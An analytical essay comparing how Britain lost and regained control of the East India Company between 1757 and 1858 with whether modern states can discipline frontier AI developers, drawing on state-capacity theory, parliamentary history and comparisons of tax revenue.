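# Can modern states discipline AI developers better than Britain disciplined the East India Company?

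## What does it mean for a company to escape state control?

The East India Company was an English trading firm that taxed and governed much of India for about a century, with its own army and courts, while governments in London struggled to control it. In 2026 several writers compared it with today's large technology firms, including those that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The historian William Dalrymple made the comparison in a New York Times essay on 28 August, which DT Next republished as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. In June, Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) had drawn a similar parallel with the rocket company SpaceX in *Outsourcing the final frontier*. An obvious reply is that a modern state is much stronger than eighteenth-century Britain. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what kind of strength a state needs to control a firm, and on what would count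 as a firm escaping control.

### State capacity and the two kinds of state power

Political scientists call a state's ability to carry out its decisions state capacity. They divide it in various ways, but four parts matter here. Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise revenue, which takes assessors, records and collectors as well as a tax law. Administrative capacity is the ability to gather information and run programmes, which depends on officials. Legal capacity is the ability to make rules and have courts apply them, even against defendants with better lawyers than the state has. Coercive capacity is the ability to use force, from police officers to fleets. These parts need not grow together, so a state may have a large navy and very few inspectors.

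The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, also distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. His example is the Chinese emperor, who as Son of Heaven "owned" the whole of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it, though he had trouble reaching people who were out of his sight. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example is tax on income at source, which the modern state collects without asking the taxpayer or the taxpayer's relatives, and which he thought no state could manage before about 1850. A modern tax office reaches nearly everyone but can do only what the law permits.

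Mann treated despotic power and infrastructural power as independent of each other. Medieval European kingdoms had little of either. Ancient empires such as Rome had much despotic power but little infrastructural power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards having both, while capitalist democracies have great infrastructural power and little despotic power.

Mann thought, however, that modern democracies were strong against individuals and weaker groups but "feeble in relation to dominant groups", at least by comparison with most states in history. He also allowed that a state with great infrastructural power might still be the instrument of forces outside it. He warned that his generalisations about industrial societies were more tentative than those about agrarian ones. Still, a very large AI developer could plausibly count as a dominant group, so his theory supports both those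 who worry about companies escaping state control and those who dismiss that worry.

### Discipline and escape

Disciplining a firm here means making it stop, change or reveal something against its wishes. A government disciplines an AI developer if it forces the firm to withdraw a product, tighten its security or hand over test results it would rather keep private. Pledges that firms make because it suits them do not count.

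A company has escaped state control when it can persistently defy its home state on important matters and the state cannot make it comply without suffering more harm than it will accept. The home state is the one where the company has its legal seat, so a company that ignores a weak government abroad has not escaped in this sense. The limit on harm is the contestable part of the definition, since it makes escape depend partly on what the state will tolerate. A government may have the police and laws it needs to seize a company's buildings tomorrow, but if it will never accept the resulting damage to its own army or finances, it has lost control of that company.

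Arguments about corporate power often run four different conditions together.

A state may delegate some of its powers to a firm. The East India Company's charter allowed it to make treaties, govern territory, administer justice and wage war, and the political scientists Phillips and Sharman call such firms company-states. But a charter is a grant, and governments have taken such grants back. Marcuzzi and Terzi cite the Hudson's Bay Company, which had to give up its chartered privileges in return for payment and whose lands passed to Canada in 1869.

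A firm may influence the government so that it is less likely to issue orders the firm dislikes, which is different from being able to ignore those orders once they are issued. In 1693 a parliamentary investigation found the Company guilty of bribery and insider trading. According to Marcuzzi and Terzi, it was paying £1,200 a year to prominent members of Parliament and ministers. Many members also owned shares in the Company, though the number is uncertain. Dalrymple says about 40% of the House of Commons were shareholders, while NDTV's *ईस्ट इंडिया कंपनी जैसा साम्राज्य खड़ा कर रहे हैं AI दिग्गज*, an Indian broadcaster's account of his essay, says nearly a quarter held shares or drew Company pay by the 1770s.

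A firm may also defy the government once, or threaten to. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cut SpaceX's government contracts, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened in return to decommission the Dragon capsule, which would have cut the US government off from the International Space Station. Marcuzzi and Terzi rightly treat the episode as a sign of how dependent Washington has become. But a year later they still described SpaceX as NASA's main launch provider.

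Only the last condition, being beyond correction, counts as escape. It requires that, over years, the state's remedies repeatedly fail or have consequences too serious for the state to use them. By this standard, the East India Company is a less clear example than its reputation suggests, because Parliament intervened repeatedly and the state eventually took over.

### The Company and the AI developers

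The Crown chartered the Company in 1600, with a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Dalrymple dates its right to wage war to that first charter, while The World's *The company and the state* (2022) dates its power to raise its own ships and soldiers, and to make or break peace, to 1661. In 1757 the Company won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey. A Lowy Institute review of Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* follows him in describing this as closer to a palace coup that Bengali bankers paid for. In 1765 the Company acquired the right to tax Bengal. By 1772 it had run out of money, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and put a government-appointed governor-general over its territories. A further act in 1784 strengthened ministers' supervision but left the charter in place. The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. In 1858, after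 a great rebellion in India, the Crown took over its territories.

A frontier AI developer is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which can write, program and analyse across many fields. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known independent ones; Google develops such models inside a much larger business. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very quickly. In July 2026, *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance* (Jagannathan, 2026) described both as close to trillion-dollar valuations and preparing to list on the stock market. At the end of September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

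Comparing a company's market value with a country's gross domestic product does not quite work, because market value is what investors would pay today for a claim on all of the company's future profits, while gross domestic product is one year's output. Dalrymple makes this comparison between Germany and Nvidia, which designs the chips that AI developers use and has a market value of $5 trillion. He uses a better measure for the East India Company, whose annual spending in Britain, around £8.5 million by the end of the eighteenth century, equalled about a quarter of the British government's spending.

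Claims about the Company's trade vary even more. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, says the Company accounted for half of global trade in the early nineteenth century, while the Lowy Institute's review says half of *Britain's* trade. Dalrymple writes that it carried about three-quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. Marcuzzi and Terzi, who chart the same decade, caution that their data cover all British trade with Asia and so set only an upper bound for the Company's trade. It is probably safer to describe the Company as enormous than to rely on any single percentage.

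### Who compares them, and what they claim

Dalrymple makes the boldest claim, that the big technology firms have taken on attributes of sovereign states in the past decade and are now in many ways as powerful as the Company at its height. In *The Anarchy*, which he finished in 2019, he had called the largest modern corporations "tame beasts" beside the militarised Company (quoted in a review on History News Network). He changed his mind largely because of Ukraine, where SpaceX's Starlink satellites came to link drones, artillery and front-line units after Russian strikes in 2022 destroyed the ground networks.

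Dalrymple's evidence about AI developers in particular is thinner. NDTV reports that he cites OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the arms maker Anduril to counter enemy drones. He also notes that in June 2025 the US Army commissioned OpenAI's chief product officer and executives of two other firms as reserve lieutenant colonels. He sees the commissions as a step by technology executives into federal power, but they could as easily be seen as giving the state more power over the executives, since reserve officers take orders. Selling to an army is also very different from owning one, as the East India Company did.

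He is more hopeful about the remedy than the comparison suggests. According to Common Dreams, the essay concludes that "states can master corporations" and that the instruments for doing so still exist, but that governments lack the political nerve to use them.

Marcuzzi and Terzi make the most detailed comparison. They find five features of the chartered companies in the modern space industry: a mixture of public and private purposes, a legal vacuum, monopoly, a blurred line between the firm's interest and the state's, and rivalry between states. Their main case is SpaceX, whose share of all mass launched into orbit rose from below 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025. They draw on the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, which is the capacity to set the rules within which others must act, rather than to win a particular dispute. They concede that space has no peoples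 to conquer or tax, but argue that firms accumulate power there in the same way.

Their paper mentions AI only as a field to which its argument might extend. The mixture of purposes, the blurred interests and the rivalry between states apply fairly well to AI developers. The legal vacuum does not, at least at home, because an American developer works on American soil and is subject to American courts. Monopoly is also a doubtful fit while several developers compete at the frontier.

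*The Invisible Charter*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the only comparison that deals directly with frontier AI laboratories. It describes a "Dependency Erosion Pipeline" in which a country comes to rely on a laboratory's technology, the laboratory then begins to set the country's norms, and the country finally loses what the paper calls cognitive sovereignty. It proposes fairer access to computing power, compulsory transparency about how models behave, and guarantees that a country can switch suppliers. The paper is about countries that cannot audit, replicate or refuse the technology. Their position resembles Bengal's under the East India Company, so the argument could be right about all of them without showing that any developer is escaping the US government's control.

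Other writers use the comparison with the Company for different purposes. In *Joshua Ehrlich on the East India Company*, a conversation with Venkat, the historian is interested in how both kinds of firm took up science and education, which people had long thought of as the state's work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026) uses the analogy to warn against public ownership of chip and AI firms, because Adam Smith blamed the Company's failings on its being a public-private hybrid. On that reading, a government that takes a stake in a developer to control it may create the kind of company it wants to prevent.

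### The objection from state capacity, and the reply

Britain was dealing with a firm whose soldiers, revenues and records were on another continent, which counts against most of these writers' views. By 1803 the Company had some 200,000 men under arms, roughly twice as many as the British Army, and it collected taxes in India. An American AI developer has no power to tax and no troops to turn away a court officer. Its headquarters, bank accounts and senior staff are inside the territory of a state that can, in Mann's description, tax at source, call up stored information immediately and enforce its will within the day almost anywhere. The developer also needs electricity, chips, payments and enforceable contracts, all of which the state can interrupt.

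The Company lost to the British state, which disbanded its navy, absorbed its army and took its territories. If a government with weak infrastructural power could subdue a firm with a private army, a government with strong infrastructural power ought to be able to subdue a firm without one, and in much less than a century. Jagannathan gives the recent example of China, which quickly curbed the internet firm Alibaba when it seemed to have outgrown its remit. This example is less reassuring for democracies, because China's rulers also have the despotic power that Mann thought democracies lack.

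The usual reply is that capacity affects how quickly a firm moves toward escape, but not whether it does. A firm supplies something that the state comes to rely on. Discipline becomes more damaging with each year of reliance, because an interruption would hurt the armed forces, the public finances or the contest with a rival country. The state keeps all its legal powers, but at some point using them would do more damage than any government will accept. By the definition given earlier, the firm has then escaped, even though it has no army and may never have refused an order in public. Marcuzzi and Terzi describe something similar in the space industry, where they expect Washington to go easy on SpaceX for fear of falling behind China.

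This reply deserves to be taken seriously, but it assumes that states have more and more to lose by disciplining a company. There is decent evidence of this for SpaceX, including an estimate that it is about ten years ahead of its competitors, but less for AI developers. A government that cuts off one AI developer can buy from another, as long as the others remain close behind and do not act together.

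An AI developer's escape from state control might not be slower than the East India Company's. State capacity slows an escape, but the technology may speed it up. *The Invisible Charter* says the Company's path now runs at the speed of a web request instead of a sailing ship, and *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that governments are struggling to keep up with the pace of new products. The two effects could cancel out, or the effect of the technology could be larger.

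Even a temporary escape can do harm. The Crown took over from the Company in 1858, too late to help the people who died in the Bengal famine of 1769–70. According to NDTV, the Company raised taxes during the famine, which killed at least a million people and by some estimates nearly ten million. The newsletter article *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026) quotes Dalrymple's estimate that perhaps a fifth of the province's population died.

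Much of the disagreement comes from treating state power as a single quantity, when a government needs four separate things to discipline a firm. Suppose it wants a developer to stop offering a dangerous model. It needs the power to act, which means officials who can find the computers and shut off access. It needs legal authority, which in a democracy means a statute that covers the case and a court that agrees. It needs to know when to act, which requires evidence about the model before the harm is done. And it must be willing to act, even if that means losing services and tax revenue and perhaps falling behind a rival.

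The objection from state capacity is strongest on whether a state has the power to control a company. Dalrymple's complaint about lack of nerve concerns whether the state is willing to use that power, and so does his account of the Company's rescue. Parliament could have let the Company fail in 1773. He argues that Parliament lent it money instead because British public credit depended heavily on Company stock and a large share of MPs owned some.

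## How did the Company slip out of British control, and how was it brought back?

The Company had effectively ruled Bengal for eight years when Parliament lent it money in 1773. Its charters had given it many of the powers it needed to do this, though none included an instruction to conquer a province, and the Crown had kept the right to revoke those powers.

### What the charters gave and what the state kept

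The first charter, which Elizabeth I granted on 31 December 1600, gave the Company fewer powers than later writers often suppose. Ilbert (1922), a former Clerk of the House of Commons who had served in the government at Calcutta, describes its terms in his legal history, *The Government of India*. The merchants received the sole right to English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan for fifteen years. They could make by-laws for their employees and punish breaches with fines or imprisonment, as long as the by-laws did not conflict with English law. Ilbert compares these powers to those of an ordinary town or trading corporation. He mentions no right to make war or treaties, and the commentary in *Charter of the East India Company* calls the lack of these rights a clear disadvantage against the Dutch company, which had both. Dalrymple and Marcuzzi and Terzi trace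 the right of war to 1600, but they seem to be attributing powers from later grants to the first one.

The wider powers came from the Stuart kings, usually to deal with a practical problem. The Company could not keep order on long voyages with fines alone, so in 1615 James I let it issue commissions under martial law, with a jury in capital cases. In 1623 he extended this to offences on land. Charles II's charter of 1661 allowed the Company to fortify its trading posts, to appoint governors who judged civil and criminal cases by English law, and to make war or peace with non-Christian peoples where it traded. In 1669 Charles granted the Company Bombay for £10 a year, in a charter that The World identifies as the first to mention sovereignty. The Company gained the right to coin rupees in 1677, to raise an army in 1683 and to appoint admirals in 1686.

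The Company guarded these powers against the king's own officers. In 1687, when ministers discussed whether the king or the Company should charter a new town corporation at Madras, the Company's governor asked that the Company do it. He warned that men who held the king's commission in India would have "the wind of extraordinary honour in their heads" and that the Company would end up having to remove them. Two years later the Company resolved that revenue "must make us a nation in India". This resolution supports the view of the historian Philip Stern, who coined the term company-state, that the Company was a kind of government long before it held Bengal.

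On paper, the Crown kept the final say. Elizabeth could end the first charter on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the realm. From 1609 the charter had no end date, but the king could cancel it on three years' notice. The 1683 charter reserved the king's sovereignty over the Company's forts and his right to make war and peace himself whenever he chose. Parliament could also legislate. In January 1694 the Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless an act of Parliament prohibited it. Parliament passed its first act on the trade in 1698, and under it a rival company received the monopoly.

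Neither measure worked as its supporters had hoped. The Company told its agents in the East to ignore the Commons' resolution and to show no mercy to unlicensed traders, whom it called interlopers. It also bought £315,000 of the rival's £2 million capital, and the two firms merged in stages between 1702 and 1709. But the merged Company legally existed under the rival's charter, so from then on it owed its monopoly to Parliament.

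As Marcuzzi and Terzi point out, the state disciplined such companies by attaching conditions when it renewed their privileges, and had no regulator to watch them between renewals. This method was weak because renewals were rare. In 1744 Parliament had extended the monopoly to 1780, so when the Company won control of Bengal in 1757, the next renewal was 23 years away. Parliament could legislate sooner, but it didn't have to examine the Company before then.

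### Conquest first, approval afterwards

The Company first improvised an army during a war between Britain and France. In about 1748 it raised a small body of Indian soldiers at Madras, following the French example, and added some Europeans, a few of whom it had smuggled aboard its ships in England. Parliament provided for the army's discipline only in 1754, in an act that also allowed English courts to punish the Company's governors and councils for oppression.

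The Nawab of Bengal, who ruled the province in the name of the Mughal emperor, seized the Company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Company officers at Madras planned to retake it with Vice-Admiral Watson, who commanded the king's ships in those waters. A council of war agreed that the captors would keep half of any plunder and hold the other half until they learned what the Crown wanted. Robert Clive, a Company officer, helped retake Calcutta and defeated the Nawab at Plassey in June 1757. The Company could then choose Bengal's rulers.

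The Crown responded with two charters. The first, in 1757, gave the Company the half of the plunder that the captors had set aside. The second, in 1758, let it keep whatever its own forces had taken since or took in future, provided that it was fighting to redress or prevent an injury. The Company could also give up land without the Crown's consent if it had conquered that land from Indian rulers, but not if it had taken it from the subjects of a European power.

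The king's navy took part in the Plassey campaign, so it was not an act of defiance. But men in India had decided to overthrow a government, and London had only to settle who owned the proceeds. London had so little say partly because letters took months to arrive. Muir (1915), in *The Making of British India*, subtitles his chapter on 1756 to 1765 "Power without responsibility".

The grant of Bengal's revenues followed the same order. Clive went home in 1760 and returned as governor, with extraordinary powers, after five years of confusion. In August 1765 he obtained from the emperor, Shah Alam, the *diwani*, the right to collect and spend the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Neither the Crown nor Parliament was a party to the grant. Ilbert thinks Clive wanted the substance of territorial power without the name. The Company took the revenue and paid for the army, a puppet Nawab remained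 responsible for criminal justice, and Indian officials went on collecting the taxes until 1772.

The Company was now both a corporation in London that Parliament could regulate and the emperor's revenue minister in Bengal. According to Ilbert, it appealed to whichever authority suited it, and as the emperor's agent it could defend actions that would have been hard to defend under English law. Marcuzzi and Terzi report that as late as 1783 the Company argued that territory it had gained by negotiating with Indian rulers was its own property, although the British government had spent enormous sums on naval and military operations to protect it.

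The directors in London were losing control as well. In the early eighteenth century a clerk earned £10 a year after five years in India, and a member of a governor's council earned £80. Pay remained very low, so the Company's servants made their money from private trade, extortion and bribes. A Commons committee later counted £5,940,987 in presents from the princes and other inhabitants of Bengal between 1757 and 1766, not including the grant Clive received after Plassey.

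Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The agent who does the work knows more about it than the principal who pays for it, and may want something different. Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states flourished partly because they managed this problem across oceans better than the governments of the time could. By the 1760s the Company was managing it badly. Its directors could not control Bengal, and ministers who wanted to do so had to work through them.

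### From the inquiry of 1766 to the Regulating Act

After the shareholders heard about the *diwani*, they raised the dividend from 6% to 10% in 1766 and to 12.5% in 1767, against the directors' wishes. The public was angry at the fortunes Company men were bringing home, and lawyers asked whether a trading company could acquire sovereign power on its own account.

On 25 November 1766, fifteen months after the grant, the Commons resolved to inquire into the Company's affairs, and in 1767 Parliament passed five acts. One overrode the shareholders by capping the dividend at 10% until the next session. Another stopped people from buying shares just before a vote. The Company could keep its territories and their revenues for two years in return for £400,000 a year. Within about two years of the grant, Parliament had taken charge of the Company's dividends, but it had not changed how the Company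 governed Bengal.

Ministers had also wrongly assumed that the Company was making enormous profits. Its servants were growing rich, but the Company itself was sliding towards bankruptcy. It owed more than £6 million, maintained an army of about 30,000 men, and paid roughly £1 million a year to the emperor, the Nawab and other Indian notables. In 1769 Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, defeated its forces in the south and dictated the terms of peace. The Bengal famine followed. Yet Parliament raised the cap on dividends to 12.5% in 1769, and the directors went on paying 12% or more.

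The Company ran out of money in 1772. In July the directors admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they had to pay over the next three months, and in August their chairman told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save the Company. Marcuzzi and Terzi link the timing to a general banking crisis that year, which made the Bank of England reluctant to keep lending. The Commons set up a secret committee to investigate. Parliament followed the committee's advice and stopped the Company from sending its own commission to supervise its employees in India, on the ground that the Company could not afford one.

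Parliament passed two acts in 1773, both by very large majorities. The first lent the Company £1.4 million. Until it repaid the loan, the Company could not pay a dividend above 6% and had to submit its accounts to the Treasury every half-year.

The second was the Regulating Act, Parliament's first direct intervention in the government of India. It named Warren Hastings, already governor of Bengal, as governor-general and gave him a council of four. They were to serve for five years, and only the king could dismiss them, at the directors' request. The Company's governments at Madras and Bombay now needed Bengal's consent to start a war or sign a treaty, except in an emergency or on special orders from the Company. The Crown would appoint the judges of a new supreme court at Calcutta. Company officials who accepted presents would forfeit double the amount, and the governor-general would receive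 £25,000 a year, presumably to remove his need for presents.

The Company kept its territories and its monopoly, and after five years it would again choose the governor-general. Parliament also avoided the question of who was sovereign in Bengal. The Commons had resolved in May 1773 that anything a subject gained by force or treaty belonged to the state, but the act gave the new council only whatever authority the old one had exercised. The directors had fourteen days to send ministers copies of the letters from Bengal on revenue, civil and military affairs, but ministers had no power over the replies.

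In India the new arrangements soon broke down. Three of the four councillors generally voted together against Hastings and could overrule him. In 1776 he gave his agents in London conditional authority to offer his resignation, and the directors accepted it. Then an opponent died and Hastings regained control of the council, so he withdrew the offer. The Calcutta judges advised that the resignation was invalid.

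The supreme court and the council also quarrelled about which of them was the higher authority, because the act did not say. In the Cossijurah case, the court's sheriff tried to execute a writ against a landholder, and Indian soldiers drove the sheriff off on the council's orders. The authorities in London did not object. The Crown's judges had tried to discipline the Company's government, and Parliament responded by cutting back their powers. Its act of 1781 took the council's side on nearly every point and removed all revenue matters and most of the council's official acts from the court's jurisdiction.

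### Fox's bill, Pitt's India Act and the trial of Hastings

In 1781 the Commons appointed two committees on India. Edmund Burke was the leading member of one, and Henry Dundas, who later ran Indian affairs for the government, chaired the other. Both committees strongly criticized the Company's rule. The Commons then passed resolutions requiring the recall of Hastings. The directors were willing to recall him, but the shareholders defied the Commons, overruled the directors and kept him in office. The Commons could not immediately force him out, because a resolution of one house is not a law and under the Regulating Act the king could dismiss Hastings only if the directors asked him to.

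Charles James Fox, who had formed a coalition government with North, tried to close this gap in 1783. His bill would have replaced the directors and the shareholders' assembly with seven commissioners named by Parliament, with full power over the Company's territories, revenues and appointments. For four years, they could have been removed only on an address from either house of Parliament. The bill passed the Commons easily, but the Lords rejected it after George III intervened against it. The king then dismissed the government.

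Marcuzzi and Terzi present this episode as part of the Company's long resistance to reform. Ilbert gives more weight to the fear that Fox's party would control every job in India, and to the king's hostility. His explanation seems better, because within a year William Pitt passed an act that rested on much the same principle but avoided the objection about jobs.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control, made up of the Chancellor of the Exchequer, a secretary of state and four other privy councillors. The Board could see all the Company's papers and direct everything to do with the government and revenues of its territories. The Company's directors submitted their dispatches for India to the Board, which could approve, change or reject them. The directors had to send the changed version, and if they delayed, the Board could have its own orders sent without their agreement. For confidential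 business, the Board used a committee of up to three directors, who forwarded its orders to India without telling the other directors.

Shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved, and the Crown could now recall any of the Company's officials in India, so the shareholders could not have repeated what they did for Hastings. The directors kept their trade and their right to make appointments, which was important to them. Marcuzzi and Terzi note that the act passed only with the Company's assent. The system lasted in substance until 1858, and in practice one member came to exercise the Board's powers as a minister for India.

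Some other provisions of the 1784 act achieved little. Officials had to declare on oath what property they had brought home from India, until Parliament repealed the rule in 1786. A special court of judges, peers and members of Parliament, meant to try crimes committed in India, seems never to have sat. The act also declared that conquest was "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", and forbade the governor-general to go to war without authority from London unless the other side had begun a war or was preparing to. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, nevertheless annexed so much territory that he put the Company back into financial difficulty. He was a politician and not a Company servant, so his wars are better evidence of London's trouble in controlling its own appointees than of the Company's independence.

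The Board was much more effective against the directors. In 1788 it sent four royal regiments to India and charged their cost to the Company's revenues. The directors argued that they need not pay for troops they had not requested. Pitt settled the dispute in the Board's favour with an act, although he had to accept a limit on the number of soldiers it could charge for. The act also required the directors to submit the Company's accounts to Parliament every year.

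Parliament pursued Hastings himself through impeachment, an old procedure in which the Commons bring charges and the Lords give the verdict. The Commons impeached him in 1787, two years after he left India, chiefly for his treatment of Indian rulers and for taking presents. Burke led the prosecution when the trial opened in February 1788, and the Lords acquitted Hastings in April 1795. The trial changed neither the law nor the Company's institutions. It may have made later officials more careful, since seven years on trial was itself a kind of punishment, but it was far too slow to control a governor. By 1813 opinion had turned so far in Hastings's favour that members of the Commons stood when he came in to give evidence for the Company.

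### The Company loses its trade, its patronage and its territories

After 1793 the Company's privileges ran for twenty years at a time. Parliament renewed them that year, just after war broke out with France, and changed little of importance. The next three acts each took something substantial away from the Company.

A Commons committee examined the Company for about four years before the act of 1813. Napoleon had closed the ports of Europe to British merchants, who wanted to trade with Asia instead. At the end of 1811 Lord Melville told the directors that the government would not recommend renewing the Company's charter unless they opened the Indian trade to private ships and goods. The Company answered that it needed its trading profits to pay for governing its Indian territories. But its accounts were so confused that nobody could tell whether it made any trading profit except on tea.

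The act opened trade with India to all British subjects, with some restrictions, and made the Company keep separate accounts for commerce and government. It also declared the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's territories, a subject the Regulating Act had avoided forty years earlier. The Company kept the China trade, the tea monopoly and the administration of India for another twenty years. Ministers were in a strong bargaining position because the Company's monopoly would soon expire unless Parliament renewed it.

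In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's remaining monopolies and ordered it to wind up its commercial business. The Company would now hold India in trust for the Crown. Its shareholders did well out of the change, since they were to get a yearly dividend of 10.5%, or £630,000, from India's revenues. The directors still appointed the officials who governed India, so Britain still ruled it through the Company.

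In 1853 Parliament stopped granting the Company fixed terms and left it in charge only until Parliament decided otherwise. The number of directors fell from 24 to 18, six of whom the Crown would appoint. The directors also lost their patronage, and candidates now entered the civil service in India by competitive examination. Authority remained divided between the directors and the Board of Control.

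The Company's rule in India ended after many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857. Lord Palmerston introduced a bill in February 1858 to transfer the government of India to the Crown, but his ministry fell over an unrelated bill. Lord Derby's government passed an act to the same effect later that year. A secretary of state took over the powers of both the directors and the Board, with a council of fifteen to advise him, seven of whom the Company's directors elected. The Crown also acquired the Company's army, navy and property. Many of the Company's European soldiers said Parliament could not transfer them without a fresh enlistment and a bounty, and the government offered them their discharge.

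Much of the old system survived the transfer. The staff of the Company's London office moved into the new department, and Indian revenues still paid the Company's dividend and debts. The Company was not formally dissolved until 1874.

The gaps between these dates roughly measure response lag, the time from a firm's act or a new capability until a state measure takes effect.

| From | To | Interval |
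|---|---|---|
| Bengal revenue grant, August 1765 | Commons inquiry, November 1766 | 15 months |
| Bengal revenue grant, 1765 | First cap on dividends, 1767 | About 2 years |
| Bengal revenue grant, 1765 | Regulating Act, 1773 | 8 years |
| Plassey, 1757 | Regulating Act, 1773 | 16 years |
| Bengal revenue grant, 1765 | Pitt's India Act, 1784 | 19 years |
| Plassey, 1757 | Pitt's India Act, 1784 | 27 years |
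| Bengal revenue grant, 1765 | End of the monopoly of trade with India, 1813 | 48 years |
| Bengal revenue grant, 1765 | Crown takes over, 1858 | 93 years |
| Directors admit the shortfall, July 1772 | Regulating Act, June 1773 | 11 months |

How long Britain took therefore depended on what it was trying to control: about two years for the Company's dividends, eight for the membership of its government in Bengal, and nineteen for its orders to India. Once the Company had to ask for help, Parliament acted in less than a year.

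### Was the state weak, or only weak in India?

France also had a company trading in India, but kept it under much closer control. Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, founded it in 1664 as an instrument of royal policy. Marcuzzi and Terzi report that the Crown controlled it directly and that the king supplied a fifth of its capital. In 1769, four years after the English company was granted Bengal's revenues, the French Crown suspended its own company's monopoly and the state took over the business. Unlike the British government, the king did not need the votes of a parliament in which shareholders sat. But the English company's victories had already ended French influence in southern India, so he was shutting down a business with little left to protect. The comparison suggests that distance alone did not put a company beyond control, and that who owned it and who appointed its managers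 also mattered. We cannot tell from this case whether the French Crown could have disciplined a company that had won.

One explanation is that a weak British state lost control of the Company and regained it as the state grew stronger. In line with this, Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states in general prospered while sovereign states were weak and declined later, partly because Europeans came to draw a sharper line between political power and private business. The 93 years between the revenue grant and the Crown's takeover seem to fit this explanation.

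Growth in the state's capability explains the early dates less well. In 1767 Parliament was already strong enough to overrule the shareholders of the country's largest company on their own dividend, but it left the government of Bengal alone. By 1773 it was choosing the people who would run that government. It is hard to believe that the British state became much more capable in those six years. The differences were that the Company had run out of money and that committees had examined its affairs.

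The other explanation, that Britain was already strong at home but lacked reach, information and will in India, accounts for more of what happened up to 1784. Its reach was so limited that soldiers could chase away a sheriff, and its information was so poor that ministers thought the Company was rich when it was nearly bankrupt. Fox's bill failed for lack of will, or more exactly because politicians who agreed that someone should control India could not agree to let Fox do it. Pitt's solution needed no new officials in Bengal because it controlled the directors, who lived in London and whose letters ministers could read and rewrite.

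The first explanation still has some force for India itself, however. Britain gradually took over the administration that the Company had built there, rather than building a separate one to supervise the Company. It began with the Company's correspondence in 1784 and ended with its army and staff in 1858. In Mann's terms, the Company held infrastructural power in British India before the state did.

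Ilbert thought it close to inevitable that when a chartered company governs a large territory, its home government will soon have to accept financial responsibility and then take direct control. The Dutch East India Company's history partly supports him, since according to Marcuzzi and Terzi it was effectively bankrupt when the Dutch state nationalised it in 1795. But his argument depends on a company running out of money, and one that stayed solvent might not come under state control.

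Both explanations also assume that the state had a clear authority over the Company to lose. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* treats the Company as part of a wider European change from layered sovereignty, which several bodies shared, to a hierarchy with the state at the top. On this view, the politicians of the 1760s were partly claiming a power that the state had not held before. Parliament's reluctance in 1773 to say who was sovereign is consistent with that. But the Crown had reserved its sovereignty over the Company's forts as early as 1683, so the claim was old, even if nobody had tested it on anything as large as Bengal.

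This report earlier defined escape as lasting defiance for which the state has no remedy it is prepared to use. The best candidate for such an escape is the period from 1773 to 1784. Before 1773, ministers had given the Company few orders about Bengal that it could disobey. Over the next eleven years, the Company's soldiers turned away an officer of a royal court, and its shareholders kept a governor-general whom the Commons wanted to remove. After 1784, ministers could rewrite the Company's dispatches and recall its officials. If this was an escape, it lasted eleven years at most and was only partial, because the Company still needed Parliament to extend its privileges in 1781.

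## Does a state that taxes heavily have a stronger hold over a firm?

Britons were paying some of the highest taxes in Europe when the Company's shareholders kept Hastings in office against the wishes of the Commons. Liberty Fund's *Taxation in 18th-Century Britain* (2016) cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, according to whom only the Dutch paid higher rates. A state can evidently raise a lot of money and still have a weak hold over one of its own companies. The much larger revenues of modern states are therefore weaker evidence that they can control AI developers than they first appear.

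### Tax as a share of national income

The economic historian O'Brien (2005), in *Fiscal and Financial Preconditions for the Rise of British Naval Hegemony*, estimates that English monarchs before 1689, including those around 1600, took 2–3% of national income in peacetime and 5–6% in war. O'Brien (2008), in *The History, Nature and Economic Significance of an Exceptional Fiscal State*, puts the share at 3–4% just before James II fled in 1688. From the 1690s it was usually 8–10% in peace and 10% or more in war, so the state was probably taking a little under a tenth of national income in the late 1760s. A 1990 review in The New York Review of Books puts the share at about 12% around 1810 and 18% in 1812–15, two or three times the French proportion.

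Modern states take far more in tax than Britain did in the East India Company's time. Taxes in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averaged 34.1% of gross domestic product in 2024, the highest level on record, and ranged from 18.3% in Mexico to 45.2% in Denmark (OECD 2025). The United States, where the leading independent AI developers have their headquarters, taxes lightly by this standard. It took 25.2% in 2023, ranking 32nd of 38 countries in *Revenue Statistics 2024* (OECD 2024). UK Public Revenue, a private compilation, puts British public revenue at about 36–37% in the 2010s, including income other than taxes. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, puts taxes across the EU at about 40%, nearly all of which goes to member states rather than the EU itself.

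| State and period | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| England, around 1600 | 2–3% in peace, 5–6% in war |
| England, just before the 1688 revolution | 3–4% |
| Britain, 1760s | 8–10% in peace, 10% or more in war |
| Britain, 1812–15 | About 18% |
| United States, 2023 | 25.2% |
| United Kingdom, 2010s | 36–37% (all public revenue) |
| European Union, 2024 | About 40% |

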